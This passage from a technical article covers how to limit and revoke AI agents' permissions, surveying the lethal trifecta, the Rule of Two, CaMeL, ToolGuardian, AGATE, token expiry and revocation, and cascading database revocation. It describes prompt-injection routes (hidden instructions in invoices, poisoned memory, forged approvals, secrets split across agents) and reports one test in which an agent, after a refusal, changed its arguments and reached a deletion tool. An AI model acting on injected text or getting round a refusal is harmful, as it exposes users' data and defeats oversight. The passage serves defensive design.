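A program can compute a closure without checking every combination of abilities. For each rule, it keeps a count of the preconditions not yet met, lowers the count when one is met, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n abilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. A hundred rules with three preconditions each would take at most a few hundred steps.

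The hard part is finding all the rules. Rule 1 in the office example is on the list only because someone searched the mailbox and found an old key. Without it, the program would have reported that the two agents were safe together. A "safe" result means only that nothing forbidden follows from the listed rules, so it can be wrong if the search missed one.

The list also goes out of date. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a finding that the share of agent tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The paper also describes servers that alter a tool after the user has approved it, or extend it a little in each session, and either change could add a rule without adding a tool.

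Agents can combine pieces of information as well as permissions. Suppose one agent sends "12", another sends "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A filter that looks for the complete code finds nothing in either message. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested this with protected records divided among several agents. Their system let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions when it checked the pieces one at a time, and none when it checked them together. The agents completed 459 of 480 authorized actions in both cases.

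The researchers constructed these pieces to demonstrate the problem. When language models wrote the messages themselves, they reassembled a prohibited record in only 3 of 60 cases, and the joint check caught all three. But the check has to recognize what the pieces form. When the records were spread across as many agents as possible, it failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, although every piece was available. The system let unidentified actions proceed. Blocking them would have been safer but would have stopped authorized work.

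Zhang, Lyu and colleagues counted a test as a success only if the system blocked the prohibited use and completed a required one in the same scenario. A filter that only recognized sensitive data never succeeded. It blocked most prohibited uses but also withheld similar data that the task was allowed to use. A system that tied each permission to a specific record and enforced the decision outside the model succeeded about 99% of the time.

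### Why capabilities are not enough for language models

Capabilities would have solved the problem with Hardy's compiler because a programmer would have decided in advance which capability went with which operation.

A language model decides which permissions to use together while it works, after reading text from anyone who can reach it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably rank instructions by source, because the software joins everything into one sequence of text before the model processes it. An assistant might hold a properly issued capability for the invoice folder and another for sending email. If text in an invoice leads it to use them together, it presents a valid token to each service, and both services accept.

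Capabilities still limit the damage. An assistant without the capability to write to outsiders can't send them the invoices, whatever it reads. But someone has to choose a set that would be acceptable even if an attacker decided how to use it. For most useful assistants that set is very small, so developers have proposed rules about which combinations to avoid and ways to prevent the model that reads untrusted text from choosing how capabilities are used.

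### Three dangerous properties

Willison names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three should be assumed vulnerable to data theft, and Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely. A link the user might click or an image loaded from a website can be enough to send data out. A single tool can also have all three properties. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public comments, access private code and publish changes.

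This is a closure rule with three preconditions. A reviewer of 40 tools can label each one with its properties and check whether all three labels appear, instead of examining all 9,880 triples. The labels depend on how the tools are set up. The accountant's original grant has all three, but under the narrow grant the assistant can send only to the manager, so it has no direct way to send anything to an outsider.

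Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person or some other reliable check should at least approve its actions. Meta gives three ways to fix an email assistant: it could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The accountant's grant uses the last of these, but writing to the spreadsheet also changes state, so a strict reader could still demand approval.

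The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers harmful changes as well as theft, but Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. The research assistant in Meta's own example reads arbitrary web pages and fills in forms, so a hostile page could get it to submit a false report. One of the rule's authors accepted the objection, and Meta changed the diagram. The rule is best read as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection. Meta also warns that people may approve requests without reading them.

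*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a comment on a security weblog under the same title, raises another ambiguity about whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, such as its memory. The answer matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent reads a hostile document on Monday and saves a note about it. On Tuesday, a new session with access to private data and email loads the note as trusted memory. Each session appears to have only two of the three properties, but the attacker's text has reached all three. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar route, in which an agent copies a forged approval into its stored history and a later task treats it as genuine.

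### Rules that depend on history

Meta allows an agent to move between configurations during a session. For example, an agent might first browse the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. The agent's permissions therefore depend on what it has already done.

David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a well-known policy of this type, the *Chinese Wall* policy, in 1989 for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any client. After opening one bank's files, the consultant may no longer open a rival bank's, but may still open an oil company's. A further rule restricts writing, because otherwise one consultant could copy the bank's secrets into the oil company's files, where a colleague who works for the rival bank could read them.

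The same approach would suit an accounting agent that serves two competing firms. The system would have to attach the history to the data as well as to the agent. Otherwise the agent could start a sub-agent with no history and give it notes from the first firm's books.

A rule against a *forbidden sequence* of calls is simpler. For example, a system might refuse to send any outside message after an agent has read private data. The system needs only a log of calls and a list of forbidden patterns, but it cannot tell whether the message contains any of the private data. The rule would block the accountant's summary, which the assistant can write only after reading the invoices, unless someone added an exception for the manager. It would also fail to block a tool that nobody had classified as sending messages, such as one that edits a shared document.

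### Following the data

*Information-flow tracking* labels each value with its source and who may see it, instead of counting tools. Anything computed from several values takes on the restrictions of all of them. The system can then check a message using the labels on the data it contains.

This is hard to do with an ordinary agent, because any word the model writes could depend on anything it has read. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks the labels and checks every tool call against a policy. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until then,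 considered CaMeL a promising exception.

For the accountant, the program would fetch the March invoices, have the second model extract the amounts, fill in the spreadsheet and email the manager. A hidden instruction to forward the folder would have no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model reading the invoice can't add one. Hidden text could still make that model return a false amount. Like Conseca, the design is less suited to requests whose steps depend on the untrusted text.

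The rules differ in what someone has to prepare and in how they treat the accountant's summary:

| Rule | What someone has to supply | Email to the manager | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three properties | labels for tools | allowed | harm that involves no theft |
| Rule of Two | labels for tools, and approvals | allowed if the manager is a trusted recipient | two properties can still do harm |
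| Forbidden sequences | patterns of calls | blocked without an exception | unlisted tools with the same effect |
| Chinese Wall | groups of competing interests | allowed | data that loses its history |
| Information flow | labels for data and recipients | allowed if the manager may see every source | false content |

An office with a few tools could start with Willison's three labels, which take minutes to assign. Tracking the data is worth the extra work when an agent has to combine private information with outside communication every day.

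### ToolGuardian

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that checks tools before an agent may use them and checks each call during a task. The system gathers evidence from a tool's description, its requests to the operating system, trial runs with simulated services, and its source code. It turns this evidence into facts, such as "this tool can reach the network", and a logic program applies written rules to them. In one example, a database tool and a GitHub client are each acceptable alone, but the system blocks a workflow that would carry database records into a GitHub update.

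For the check before use, they tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions. Each row below adds to the evidence in the rows above it:

| Evidence | Malicious tools refused | Harmless tools refused | Harmless tools restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
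| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The system performed best overall when it used trial runs, classifying 88% of the tools correctly. Its F1 score, which balances missed malicious tools against false refusals, was 0.86. A restricted tool counts as admitted in these figures. The system restricted or refused every harmless tool, so users would notice its interference more than the 88% suggests. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool but also led the system to refuse two legitimate tools with powerful functions.

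To test the check that runs during a task, Ravindran and Deochake wrote 12 scenarios with a single call and eight with several steps. The logic program classified all 20 correctly, as did a version in ordinary code and a language model with detailed instructions. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that each version followed the rules.

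Ravindran and Deochake's ablations, which removed parts of the system, are more informative. Without its rules about combinations, the version in ordinary code still got all 12 single calls right but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer workflows. When they also removed rules about exceptions and about how risk carries over between steps, it missed six prohibited workflows and blocked two legitimate calls. The language model, given the same facts but no explicit rules, wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one. Complete facts about each tool were therefore not enough without rules for combining them. Ravindran and Deochake report that running the logic program added almost no overhead and that most of the effort went into writing the rules.

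### AGATE

Just before the host carries out a tool call, AGATE checks who authorized the action separately from where its data came from. Permission to read a value does not imply permission to send it. In one example, an agent receives maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value into a public record. The agent is allowed to read the file containing the value and update the record, but the value is a password-like credential.

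AGATE checks authority using only the operator's settings and approvals that come from the host. A statement in a document that the user has already agreed has no effect. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. It applies only to the exact arguments the user saw, so an agent can't combine the recipient from one approval with the amount from another. The operator's advance permissions are less strict. When a request names several recipients, matching one of them can be enough, so a permission to email the manager might also allow an email to both the manager and an outsider.

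To track data, AGATE records short fragments of the text an agent reads, along with their source, and looks for the same fragments in outgoing messages, commands and files. This is less thorough than CaMeL's tracking because it detects copied text but not other ways the source influenced the output, so a translation or a rewritten summary can get through.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested AGATE in 12 scenarios involving business tools, under three settings. With 22 tools broadly permitted, AGATE refused 28 calls, five for lack of authority. With no tools permitted in advance, it refused 19, including 11 for lack of authority. An agent may try the same thing several times, so these counts don't show how many attacks AGATE stopped. In one case, AGATE refused a call because of where the data in it came from, but the agent then changed the arguments and reached a simulated tool for permanently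 deleting mail.

AGATE also refused eight calls across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five refusals were for legitimate reuse of text, two were for files that merely had matching names, and one correctly applied the configured policy. The researchers did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result. They removed four other false refusals by ignoring fields that only describe a command, since a description doesn't send anything anywhere.

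The evaluation of AGATE includes no ablation that isolates the effect of each part. It also compared a host where AGATE could block calls with another where it could only record them, so differences between the hosts may explain some of the results. The results therefore leave unclear how much tracking the source of data adds beyond a simpler check for known dangerous commands.

The accountant's summary would be a difficult case for AGATE because it has to repeat suppliers' names and amounts from the invoices, which is the kind of copying AGATE checks for. The operator could declare the manager a permitted destination for invoice data, but then anything else the assistant copied from that folder into its one email would go through along with the summary.

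## Ending a permission by expiry or revocation

On Friday afternoon the assistant emails the summary to the manager and no longer needs the accountant's mailbox. Its permission can end by *expiry*, at a time set in the grant, or by *revocation*, when someone withdraws the grant before it expires. Revocation rarely takes effect at once, because notice of it must first reach the service that receives the agent's calls. The time during which a withdrawn permission still works is the *exposure window*. Its length depends on how the service checks tokens and on the age of the information it checks them against.

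### Expiry and leases

Expiry is the only method that works even if nobody notices a problem. The service compares the token's end time with its own clock, without contacting anyone. With a 90-day limit, the key that LiteLLM published by mistake and never revoked would have stopped working by August 25, before an intruder used it in October.

An end time doesn't change when something goes wrong, though. If the accountant discovers on Wednesday that the assistant is reading the wrong messages, a token that lasts until Friday remains usable for two more days unless someone can revoke it. And if the service's clock runs five minutes slow, every token lasts five minutes past its end time.

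A *lease* is a permission that expires after a short time unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for programs that keep local copies of files from a shared server. During its lease, a program may rely on its copy. Before anyone changes the file, the server must get approval from every leaseholder or, if one has crashed, wait for its lease to expire. Leases of about ten seconds performed well in their file system, so a crash delayed other users only briefly.

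An agent's permission can work in a similar way. The host could obtain a five-minute lease on the invoice folder for the sub-agent and renew it while the reconciliation is open. If the host crashes or the accountant closes the task, the sub-agent loses access within five minutes without anyone sending a revocation. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that regular renewal limits how long authority lasts after the controlling program is lost. But a working sub-agent also loses access if a network fault prevents the renewal.

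### Revoking a token at the issuer

RFC 7009, the 2013 OAuth standard for revocation, lets a program that holds a token send it to the authorization server and ask for it to be invalidated. Servers that follow the standard must allow this for refresh tokens and should allow it for access tokens. If the server is temporarily unavailable, the program has to assume that the token still works and try again later.

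Only the program that received the token can make this request, which is little help if an attacker has taken over that program. Users and administrators depend on other controls the server offers, such as Google's option to delete the tokens a user has issued to an app. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, which standardizes internet protocols, would let an outside party, such as a company's sign-in provider, ask a server to revoke all of one user's tokens.

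A successful revocation request changes the authorization server's records, but a mail service that checks only a token's signature and dates does not consult them. Identity Authority's *Token Revocation* explains that a revoked token can still pass the service's check until it expires.

### Getting the news to the service

Under RFC 7662, the standard for *token introspection*, the mail service can send a token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. If the mail service checks the token on every call, a revocation takes effect on the next call. With 1,000 agents that each make 20 calls a minute, the authorization server has to answer 20,000 extra requests a minute. If the mail service reuses each answer for a minute, that falls to about 1,000, but an agent can then make up to 20 more calls with a revoked token.

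Someone also has to decide how the mail service handles calls when it can't reach the authorization server. If it refuses them all, one broken server stops every agent. If it accepts them, a thief can keep using a revoked token until the outage ends. Accepting calls may be reasonable for reading a public price list, but not for payments.

With a *status list*, a service downloads the status of many tokens at once instead of asking the issuer about each one. The issuer gives each token a position in a row of bits, sets a token's bit to 1 when someone revokes it, and signs and publishes the row. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer doesn't learn which token a service is checking, and a service can keep working from its last copy if a download fails. But that copy may be out of date. If a service downloads the list every 15 minutes and an agent makes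 20 calls a minute with a revoked token, the service could accept 300 calls before the next download.

The issuer can also tell services that a permission has ended without waiting for them to ask. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, gives the example of a user who is fired 40 minutes after receiving a one-hour token. Nothing in OAuth informs the services that accept the token, so an agent working for that user could make another 400 calls. The Shared Signals Framework fills this gap with signed messages about events such as a revoked session or a compromised account. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes identity standards, approved the final version in September 2025. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) says the work took tens of companies more than six years.

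According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, either the sender pushes each message to the service or the service collects its messages. A lost message is hard to notice because a service also receives nothing when there are no revocations, so the framework lets a service request a test message to check the connection. If a revocation message never arrives, the token works until it expires. Each pair of organizations also has to set up a connection and agree on how to identify the same user.

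In 1974, David Redell described a method that doesn't require notifying the service. Instead of a capability for the invoice folder, the assistant receives a capability for a *forwarder*, a small object that passes requests on to the folder. The owner keeps a separate capability that can switch the forwarder off. Once the owner switches it off, the assistant still holds its capability, but requests made with it no longer reach the folder. An owner who gives each agent its own forwarder can cut off one agent without affecting the others.

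The office's checking program already works this way, so the accountant can end the assistant's access there without contacting Google. This is enough only if the forwarder is the only route to the mail service. A thief who copies the OAuth token from the checking program can go straight to the mail service, so someone also has to revoke the token at Google.

| Method | Who must be reachable | What happens otherwise | Main cost |
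| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | nobody | the token still ends on time | nobody can end it early |
| Lease | the issuer, at each renewal | access ends after the current term | frequent renewals |
| Deletion at the issuer | the issuer, when someone revokes | the token works until a later attempt succeeds | services that check offline don't find out |
| Online check | the issuer, at every call | the service refuses everyone or may accept revoked tokens | an extra request for each call |
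| Status list | the list's publisher, at each download | the service uses an old copy or refuses | a delay between downloads |
| Pushed event | the service, soon after the revocation | the token works until delivery or expiry | a connection between each pair of organizations |
| Forwarder | the forwarder, at every call | access stops | a program that handles all the traffic |

Most systems need to combine methods. Expiry is the usual fallback because it still works when the other methods fail. When a faster method is working, it can shorten the time a permission remains usable after it should have ended.

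### Working out the exposure window

Suppose an agent makes r calls a minute with a token that lasts L minutes, and the service checks the token offline. If someone revokes the token t minutes after the issuer created it, the agent can still make up to

r × (L − t)

calls. At 20 calls a minute with a 60-minute token, that is 1,200 calls if the revocation comes immediately after the token is created. If revocations come at random moments in a token's life, the average is 600.

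Exchanging tokens can make the window much longer. Suppose the accountant withdraws the grant at 10:00, just after the assistant has received a one-hour token. The exchange service gives every new token a fresh hour and checks only that the previous token is genuine and has not expired:

```
10:00  assistant holds token 1                valid until 11:00
       accountant withdraws the grant
10:59  assistant trades token 1 for token 2   valid until 11:59
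11:58  sub-agent trades token 2 for token 3   valid until 12:58
```

Access lasts almost three hours, long enough for more than 3,500 calls. With n tokens, it can last nearly n hours, and if nothing limits the number of exchanges, it can continue indefinitely. Every exchange looks correct because the previous token is genuine and unexpired.

Capping each new token's expiry at that of its parent (the attenuation rule e′ ≤ e) restores the one-hour limit, so all three tokens end at 11:00. The exchange service could instead check the original grant each time, and it would then refuse the first exchange at 10:59. A designer should normally do both, since the agent is already contacting the exchange service and one more lookup adds little work. Under the cap, an agent whose job needs more than an hour has to request another token under the original grant, and the issuer can then see that the accountant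 has withdrawn that grant.

The exposure window starts when someone withdraws the permission, so it doesn't include any earlier misuse. In the Salesloft case, the companies revoked the tokens 12 days after the thief started exporting data, so most of the theft would have happened even if the revocation had taken effect instantly.

### How long deleted cloud keys keep working

A cloud provider runs its services on many servers, and a deletion reaches them at different times. Engineers call a system *eventually consistent* if its copies of the data may disagree for a while but end up the same.

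*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reports tests that Leon ran for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second until no request had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16. During that time, some requests succeeded and others failed. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another.

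The success rate also varied by location. In further tests from three of Google's cloud regions, the median over the whole window was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Southeast Asia. Leon couldn't tell from outside why the more distant machine succeeded less often.

Google's deletion screen tells users that a deleted key can no longer make requests. Leon reported the delay, and Google closed the report as "won't fix", apparently because it considers the delay a known property of the system. But two other kinds of Google credential stopped working much sooner, so scale alone doesn't explain it:

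| Credential or change | Approximate delay | Most calls possible at 20 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | 160 to 460 |
| Newer Gemini API key | 1 minute | 20 |
| Google service account key | 5 seconds | 2 |
| AWS permission change | 4 seconds | 2 |

The AWS figure comes from Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*. A four-second delay is much more serious for an agent whose credential can change permissions than for one that can only read invoices, because an intruder may be able to undo the restriction before it takes effect. AWS has fixed one such case, in which a deleted key could still be used to create a new one. For the remaining cases, Agavriloae recommends blocking the account with an organization-wide rule, which the intruder doesn't control, before deleting its keys.

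Delays also vary within one provider. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* says that changes in its key-management service usually spread within a few seconds but can take several minutes.

Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching for calls made with the key during that time. The delay before a deleted key stops working also makes it less effective to create a key for one task and delete it afterwards. The key for a ten-minute task will probably keep working for more than ten minutes after it is deleted.

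### Old permissions and new content

Even a service that checks permissions on every call can give the wrong answer if it reads an old copy of them. Google faced this problem with Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for products including Drive and YouTube. Ruoming Pang and colleagues described the system in 2019. Zanzibar keeps copies around the world so that it can answer 95% of checks in less than 10 milliseconds, but a nearby copy may be slightly out of date.

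The "new enemy" problem can arise when a server applies a folder's old permissions to its new contents. Suppose the accountant removes the assistant from a shared folder, then tells a colleague that it is safe to put the salary letters there. If the server still uses the old permissions after the colleague adds the letters, the assistant can read them, even though it lost access before they were added.

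Zanzibar prevents this by recording the order of events. When the colleague adds a letter, Drive requests a marker from Zanzibar that represents the current time, and stores it with the letter. Whenever someone tries to open the letter, Drive sends the marker with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least as recent as the marker. That data includes the assistant's removal. For older content, Zanzibar can still use a nearby copy of the data, which is faster.

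This protects new content but doesn't make revocation immediate. For a short time after the removal, the assistant might still be able to open an old invoice from the folder, because the invoice's marker dates from before the removal. Actions need stricter checks than reading. Zanzibar uses the latest permission data when it checks whether someone may modify content, and a mail service could do the same before it sends an agent's email. Ibrahim and Li's delegation graph would need similar protection if an office kept copies of it on several servers.

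### Tokens that work offline

Agents can keep narrowing and using macaroons and Biscuits even when the issuer is unreachable. But the issuer doesn't know which narrower tokens exist or where agents are using them, and a service that never goes online can't receive notice of a revocation. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) discusses using such tokens to narrow permissions along a delegation chain, and treats revocation along these chains as a problem that still needs work.

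Offline checking is the main obstacle to revocation. The office's checking program handles every request for mail, so even if it accepts a macaroon that the assistant narrowed without the program's help, it can refuse that macaroon once the accountant cancels the grant. Cancelling only the sub-agent's version is harder, because the assistant never told the checking program that it had created one.

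Each block in a Biscuit token has its own identifier, and a narrower token contains all the blocks of the token it was made from. A service that refuses one identifier therefore refuses every token containing that block, including tokens the issuer never knew about. But the service needs an up-to-date list of refused identifiers. If an outside bookkeeping service checks tokens without that list, it will accept revoked tokens until they expire.

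### NIST's guidance on tokens

On September 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens, which it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidelines recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, and that they require services to reject expired tokens. The guidelines are voluntary. They cover signed tokens that AI agents use, but not the wider risks of agent access, for which the two agencies are still writing separate guidance.

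The public draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) set out what should happen when several systems accept tokens from the same sign-in. If the provider suspects that someone has compromised the sign-in, it must be able to end the session. It must also refuse the access and refresh tokens that depend on that sign-in until the user signs in again, and tell every connected system about a revocation. The final document also covers revocation and session management, according to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

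The draft was less strict about access tokens that services check on their own. One sign-in can produce many such tokens, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that revoking them all is extremely complicated "if not technically impossible". Providers should therefore offer revocation as far as they can, and must tell customers how far it extends. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggested considering status lists and the IETF's proposal for global revocation. They also recommended systems like Shared Signals, but warned that their value depends on how timely and accurate the messages are.

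NIST and CISA revised the draft after nearly 250 public comments and changed at least its limits on how long providers may use a signing key, so the final wording on revocation may differ too. Under the draft, an office with several connected services can expect its sign-in provider to notify those services of a revocation, but should plan for some access tokens to last their full hour. An agent making 20 calls a minute could make up to 1,200 calls with each of those tokens.

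### The case against very short lifetimes

A fast agent can do a lot in an hour, so a designer might prefer tokens that last a few minutes, but long tasks then depend on many renewals. An eight-hour job with five-minute tokens needs 95 renewals. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing and the agent doesn't retry, the job has about a 9% chance of losing access before it finishes. With one-hour tokens, it needs seven renewals, and the chance is 0.7%. Retrying a failed renewal helps if the fault is brief. An agent that loses access partway through can leave work half done, for example by filling in a spreadsheet with figures from only some of the suppliers.

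Shorter token lifetimes also make outages at the issuer more serious. If 1,000 agents hold one-hour tokens that expire at evenly spread times, a ten-minute outage interrupts about a sixth of them. With five-minute tokens, the same outage interrupts all of them.

One-minute tokens lose most of the advantage of offline checking. For the same 1,000 agents, the issuer handles about 1,000 renewals a minute, as many requests as it would receive from a service that checks tokens online and reuses each answer for a minute. The exposure window is also the same. A designer who needs a window that short could use the online check instead, so that agents don't have to stop to renew their tokens.

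Automatic renewal can also undo the benefit of a short lifetime, because the assistant can use its refresh token to get new five-minute tokens long after it has sent the summary. A thief with the refresh token can often do the same. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accepted longer-lived refresh tokens in the draft because a provider can stop issuing new access tokens without making each access token revocable. For refresh tokens that programs use without a person present, they recommended extra controls, including detecting compromise and restricting use to registered devices. For high-risk applications, they suggested considering access tokens that work only once.

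Renewal keeps access temporary only if it depends on something that ends with the task. The accountant's checking program could renew the assistant's access for ten minutes at a time, as long as the task is open and it is not yet 6 pm on Friday. The program should take the task's status from the accountant or from the mail service's record that the summary has gone out. If the assistant reported the status itself, a hidden instruction in an invoice could cause it to report that the task was still open after the summary had gone out.

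## Deciding which dependent permissions fall

The accountant's grant is easy to end because one person gave it for one task. Other permissions in the office depend on people who may leave. Suppose the accountant's manager lets a reporting agent read the reconciliation spreadsheets and pass that right on, and the reporting agent then lets a chart agent read them too. When the manager resigns, the firm's owner withdraws the manager's access and then has to decide whether the two agents keep theirs.

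If the two programs lose access when the manager does, the monthly reports stop, perhaps without anyone noticing until a client asks for one. If they keep it, they continue to read financial records on the authority of someone who no longer works there. A *cascade* is the rule that withdrawing a grant also withdraws the grants that depended on it. Defining when one grant depends on another is hard, and researchers have proposed several definitions since 1976.

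*Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* (2010) distinguishes two rules for who may revoke a permission. One allows only the person who granted it, while the other allows anyone who shares the role used to grant it. Once the manager's account is closed, the first rule leaves nobody who can directly withdraw the reporting agent's permission, whereas the second lets the manager's successor withdraw it.

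### As if the grant had never existed

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976) presents the best-known cascade, which Griffiths and Wade designed for System R, a research database at IBM. The creator of a table can grant other users rights, such as reading it or adding rows, and can include the "grant option", which lets the recipient pass the right on. After a revocation, the database's permissions must be the same as if the withdrawn grant had never existed. Any later grant that relied on it would have failed, so the system revokes that grant too.

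This makes the order of the grants important. Suppose the owner has given both the manager and a partner in the firm the right to read the spreadsheets and pass that right on. Three more grants follow:

```
time 10   manager         -> reporting agent   (may pass it on)
time 20   reporting agent -> chart agent
time 30   partner         -> reporting agent   (may pass it on)
```

When the manager's grant ends, the reporting agent keeps the right because the partner also granted it. The chart agent loses the right because at time 20 the reporting agent had only the manager's grant, and without that grant it would have had nothing to pass on. The reporting agent could immediately grant the right to the chart agent again, but the charts stop until it does.

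The database can work this out without replaying the whole history. It finds the earliest remaining grant that lets the reporting agent pass the right on, here the one at time 30, and revokes every grant the reporting agent made before then. It repeats this for each recipient that loses a grant.

Comparing times also prevents agents from preserving each other's permissions. Suppose the partner isn't involved, and the chart agent grants the right back to the reporting agent at time 30. If the database let anyone with another source keep the right, each agent would count as the other's source, and both would keep it after the manager's grant ended. Under Griffiths and Wade's procedure, the only grant the reporting agent still holds dates from time 30, so its grant to the chart agent at time 20 falls. The chart agent then has no source, so its grant back to the reporting agent falls as well.

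Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that the original mechanism could deny people rights they should have kept when the same user granted the same right to the same recipient twice. Griffiths and Wade's mechanism stores only the time of the earlier grant. In the example with the partner, suppose the reporting agent grants the right to the chart agent a second time, at time 40. The partner's grant supports the second grant, so the chart agent should keep its access. But the database has no record of the grant at time 40, so it revokes that access. Fagin's version keeps every grant. The correction matters for agents because a host that delegates afresh on every run will produce many repeated grants.

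Sometimes the person who granted a right wants revocation to end it further down the chain, even for recipients that also have it from another source. If the partner's grant had come at time 15, the chart agent would have kept its access after the manager's grant ended. The manager could not have prevented this, or predicted it without seeing the reporting agent's other grants. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant and the grants that follow from it. Revoking a labelled grant also removes the grants the recipient made with the same label, even if the recipient still has the right from an unlabelled source. For agents, the natural label is the task, so the office could end every permission for the May report while the same agents kept reading the same spreadsheets for another job.

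Cascading revocation does not recover data that an agent has already copied. Griffiths and Wade explicitly left out authorized users who copy data to a place where others can read it.

### Eight kinds of revocation

Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, objected that cascading revocation can be very disruptive when someone merely changes jobs. Every grant the person made disappears, along with the grants that followed from it, and someone has to reissue them all. Programs that relied on those grants stop working. Their model adds a form of revocation that does not cascade.

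They also added negative authorizations, which are explicit denials. A denial blocks a permission without deleting it, so an administrator can suspend someone's access and restore it later. The denial also stops another administrator from granting the same access by mistake.

In 2001 Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified revocations along three dimensions. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, explain them as follows:

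- *Propagation* concerns the people and programs further down the chain. A local revocation affects only the direct recipient, while a global one also affects those the recipient authorized.
- *Dominance* concerns the recipient's other sources. A weak revocation leaves their grants alone. A strong one removes them too, if those sources got their own rights through the revoker.
- *Resilience* concerns what happens to the record. The system either deletes the grant or adds a denial that makes it inactive.

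With two options in each dimension, there are eight schemes. To compare them, suppose the partner has let the manager read the spreadsheets but has given nothing to the reporting agent. The owner revokes the first grant in this list:

```
owner           -> manager           read, may pass on
owner           -> partner           read, may pass on
partner         -> manager           read only
manager         -> reporting agent   read, may pass on
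reporting agent -> chart agent       read only
```

The four schemes that delete grants have these results:

| Scheme | Manager | Reporting agent | Chart agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak local | still reads, through the partner | keeps access, now from the owner | keeps access |
| Weak global | still reads, through the partner | loses access | loses access |
| Strong local | loses access | keeps access, now from the owner | keeps access |
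| Strong global | loses access | loses access | loses access |

In the local schemes, the system replaces the manager's grant to the reporting agent with a new one from the owner. The partner's grant to the manager does not let the manager pass the right on, so it cannot support the reporting agent's permission.

A strong local revocation suits the manager's departure because the manager loses all access but the reports continue. However, the owner becomes responsible for an agent they may know nothing about, so the replacement grant should expire soon, perhaps after 30 days, to make someone review it. A weak local revocation would suit a manager who moves to another department but still needs to read the spreadsheets for the partner. A strong global revocation would be safer if the manager had abused the access or an intruder had taken over the manager's account, because the agents' grants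 would also be suspect.

The four schemes that use denials are useful during an investigation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes how to undo them. After a weak global suspension, the administrator only has to remove the denial. For the other three, the system must also remove any replacement grants, so it has to record which denial each grant came from. The effect of a suspension also depends on whether a permission or a denial takes precedence when both exist. Bertino and colleagues give precedence to the denial, and a weak suspension then has the same effect as a strong one.

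One flaw in the classification is that the order of two actions can determine who keeps access. In an example from Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, A has authorized both B and C. B is about to grant the same right to C, and A is about to perform a strong global deletion on B. C keeps access if A acts first but loses it if B does, although A never meant to withdraw its own grant to C. People seldom act at nearly the same moment, but agents could do so routinely, and C's access would then depend on which request arrived first.

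Cramer and Casini also consider someone who can perform strong revocations and turns out to be untrustworthy. Taking that power away does not restore the grants the person deleted. They therefore use denials for every strong revocation, so that the system keeps the original grants and can reactivate them. A security agent that follows a hidden instruction could do the same damage as the untrustworthy person.

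### What a system has to remember

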